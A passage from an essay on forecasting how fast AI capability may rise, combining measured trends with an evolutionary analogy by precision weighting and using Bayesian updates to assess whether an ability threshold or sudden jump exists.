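A forecaster can combine such data with the evolutionary case by weighting each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Suppose they take the twofold speed-up so far as an estimate of how steep AI's rise will eventually be, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten, or a factor of about 3. The variance is 0.25, so the precision is 4. With a relevance correlation of 0.5, the forecast based on evolution has a variance of 0.75 and a precision of 1.33. The data then get three quarters of the weight. If the trend is a much poorer guide, with a standard deviation of two powers of ten, they get less than a sixth:

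| How far the trend may miss | Best guess without evolution | With ρ = 0.1 | With ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| By a factor of 100 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 54 |
| No data on AI | 10 | 16 | 100 |

Given a reliable trend in AI data, the evolutionary case raises the best guess for AI's speed-up by about a tenth if the correlation is 0.1, and nearly doubles it if the correlation is 0.5. Without any data on AI, a correlation of 0.5 would multiply the best guess by ten. The choice of correlation matters less as researchers learn more about AI itself.

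The forecaster's hardest decision is therefore how much to trust the trend. METR and Epoch can measure current systems quite precisely, but most of the uncertainty is about whether the trend will last until a takeoff, and more accurate tests of today's models would hardly reduce it.

### A threshold beyond the data

People who expect a threshold can reply that these graphs don't rule one out. A gauge behind the earth dam described earlier would have shown the water rising a few centimetres a day until it reached the crest. Similarly, AI progress so far should look smooth if AI is still below its threshold, as it should if there is no threshold. Both hypotheses predict the trend equally well, so the Bayes factor is 1.

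The reply is correct about any threshold above AI's current level. But it also means that the trend doesn't support such a threshold, so anyone who believes in one must be relying on their prior or on other evidence. The measurements are, however, evidence against a threshold at any level AI has already passed without a jump. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 40 per cent probability of a threshold, and thinks it equally likely to lie in any of ten stretches of ability. If AI has passed smoothly through six of them, 16 of the original 40 percentage points remain, alongside the 60 for no threshold, so the probability falls to 16/76, or 21 per cent. It would stay at 40 per cent only if the forecaster had placed all of it on levels AI has yet to reach.

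A forecaster should therefore write down where the threshold might be before the next results arrive, because afterwards they could always move it to just above the latest model. Researchers could test Byrnes's proposal by checking whether a system can keep making progress in a field without new data from people or an automatic checker. A threshold in language alone is much less plausible now, because AI systems have used language fluently for years while their measured progress has stayed within the range described above.

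The human record can inform the prior for a threshold that AI hasn't reached, but only in proportion to its relevance to AI. In an earlier example, the abruptness of the human rise raised a forecaster's probability of a threshold in individual minds from 30 to 39 per cent. If there is a 26 per cent chance that AI shares whatever caused that rise, and the forecaster would otherwise stay at 30 per cent, the probability of such a threshold in AI is (0.26 × 39) + (0.74 × 30), or about 32 per cent.
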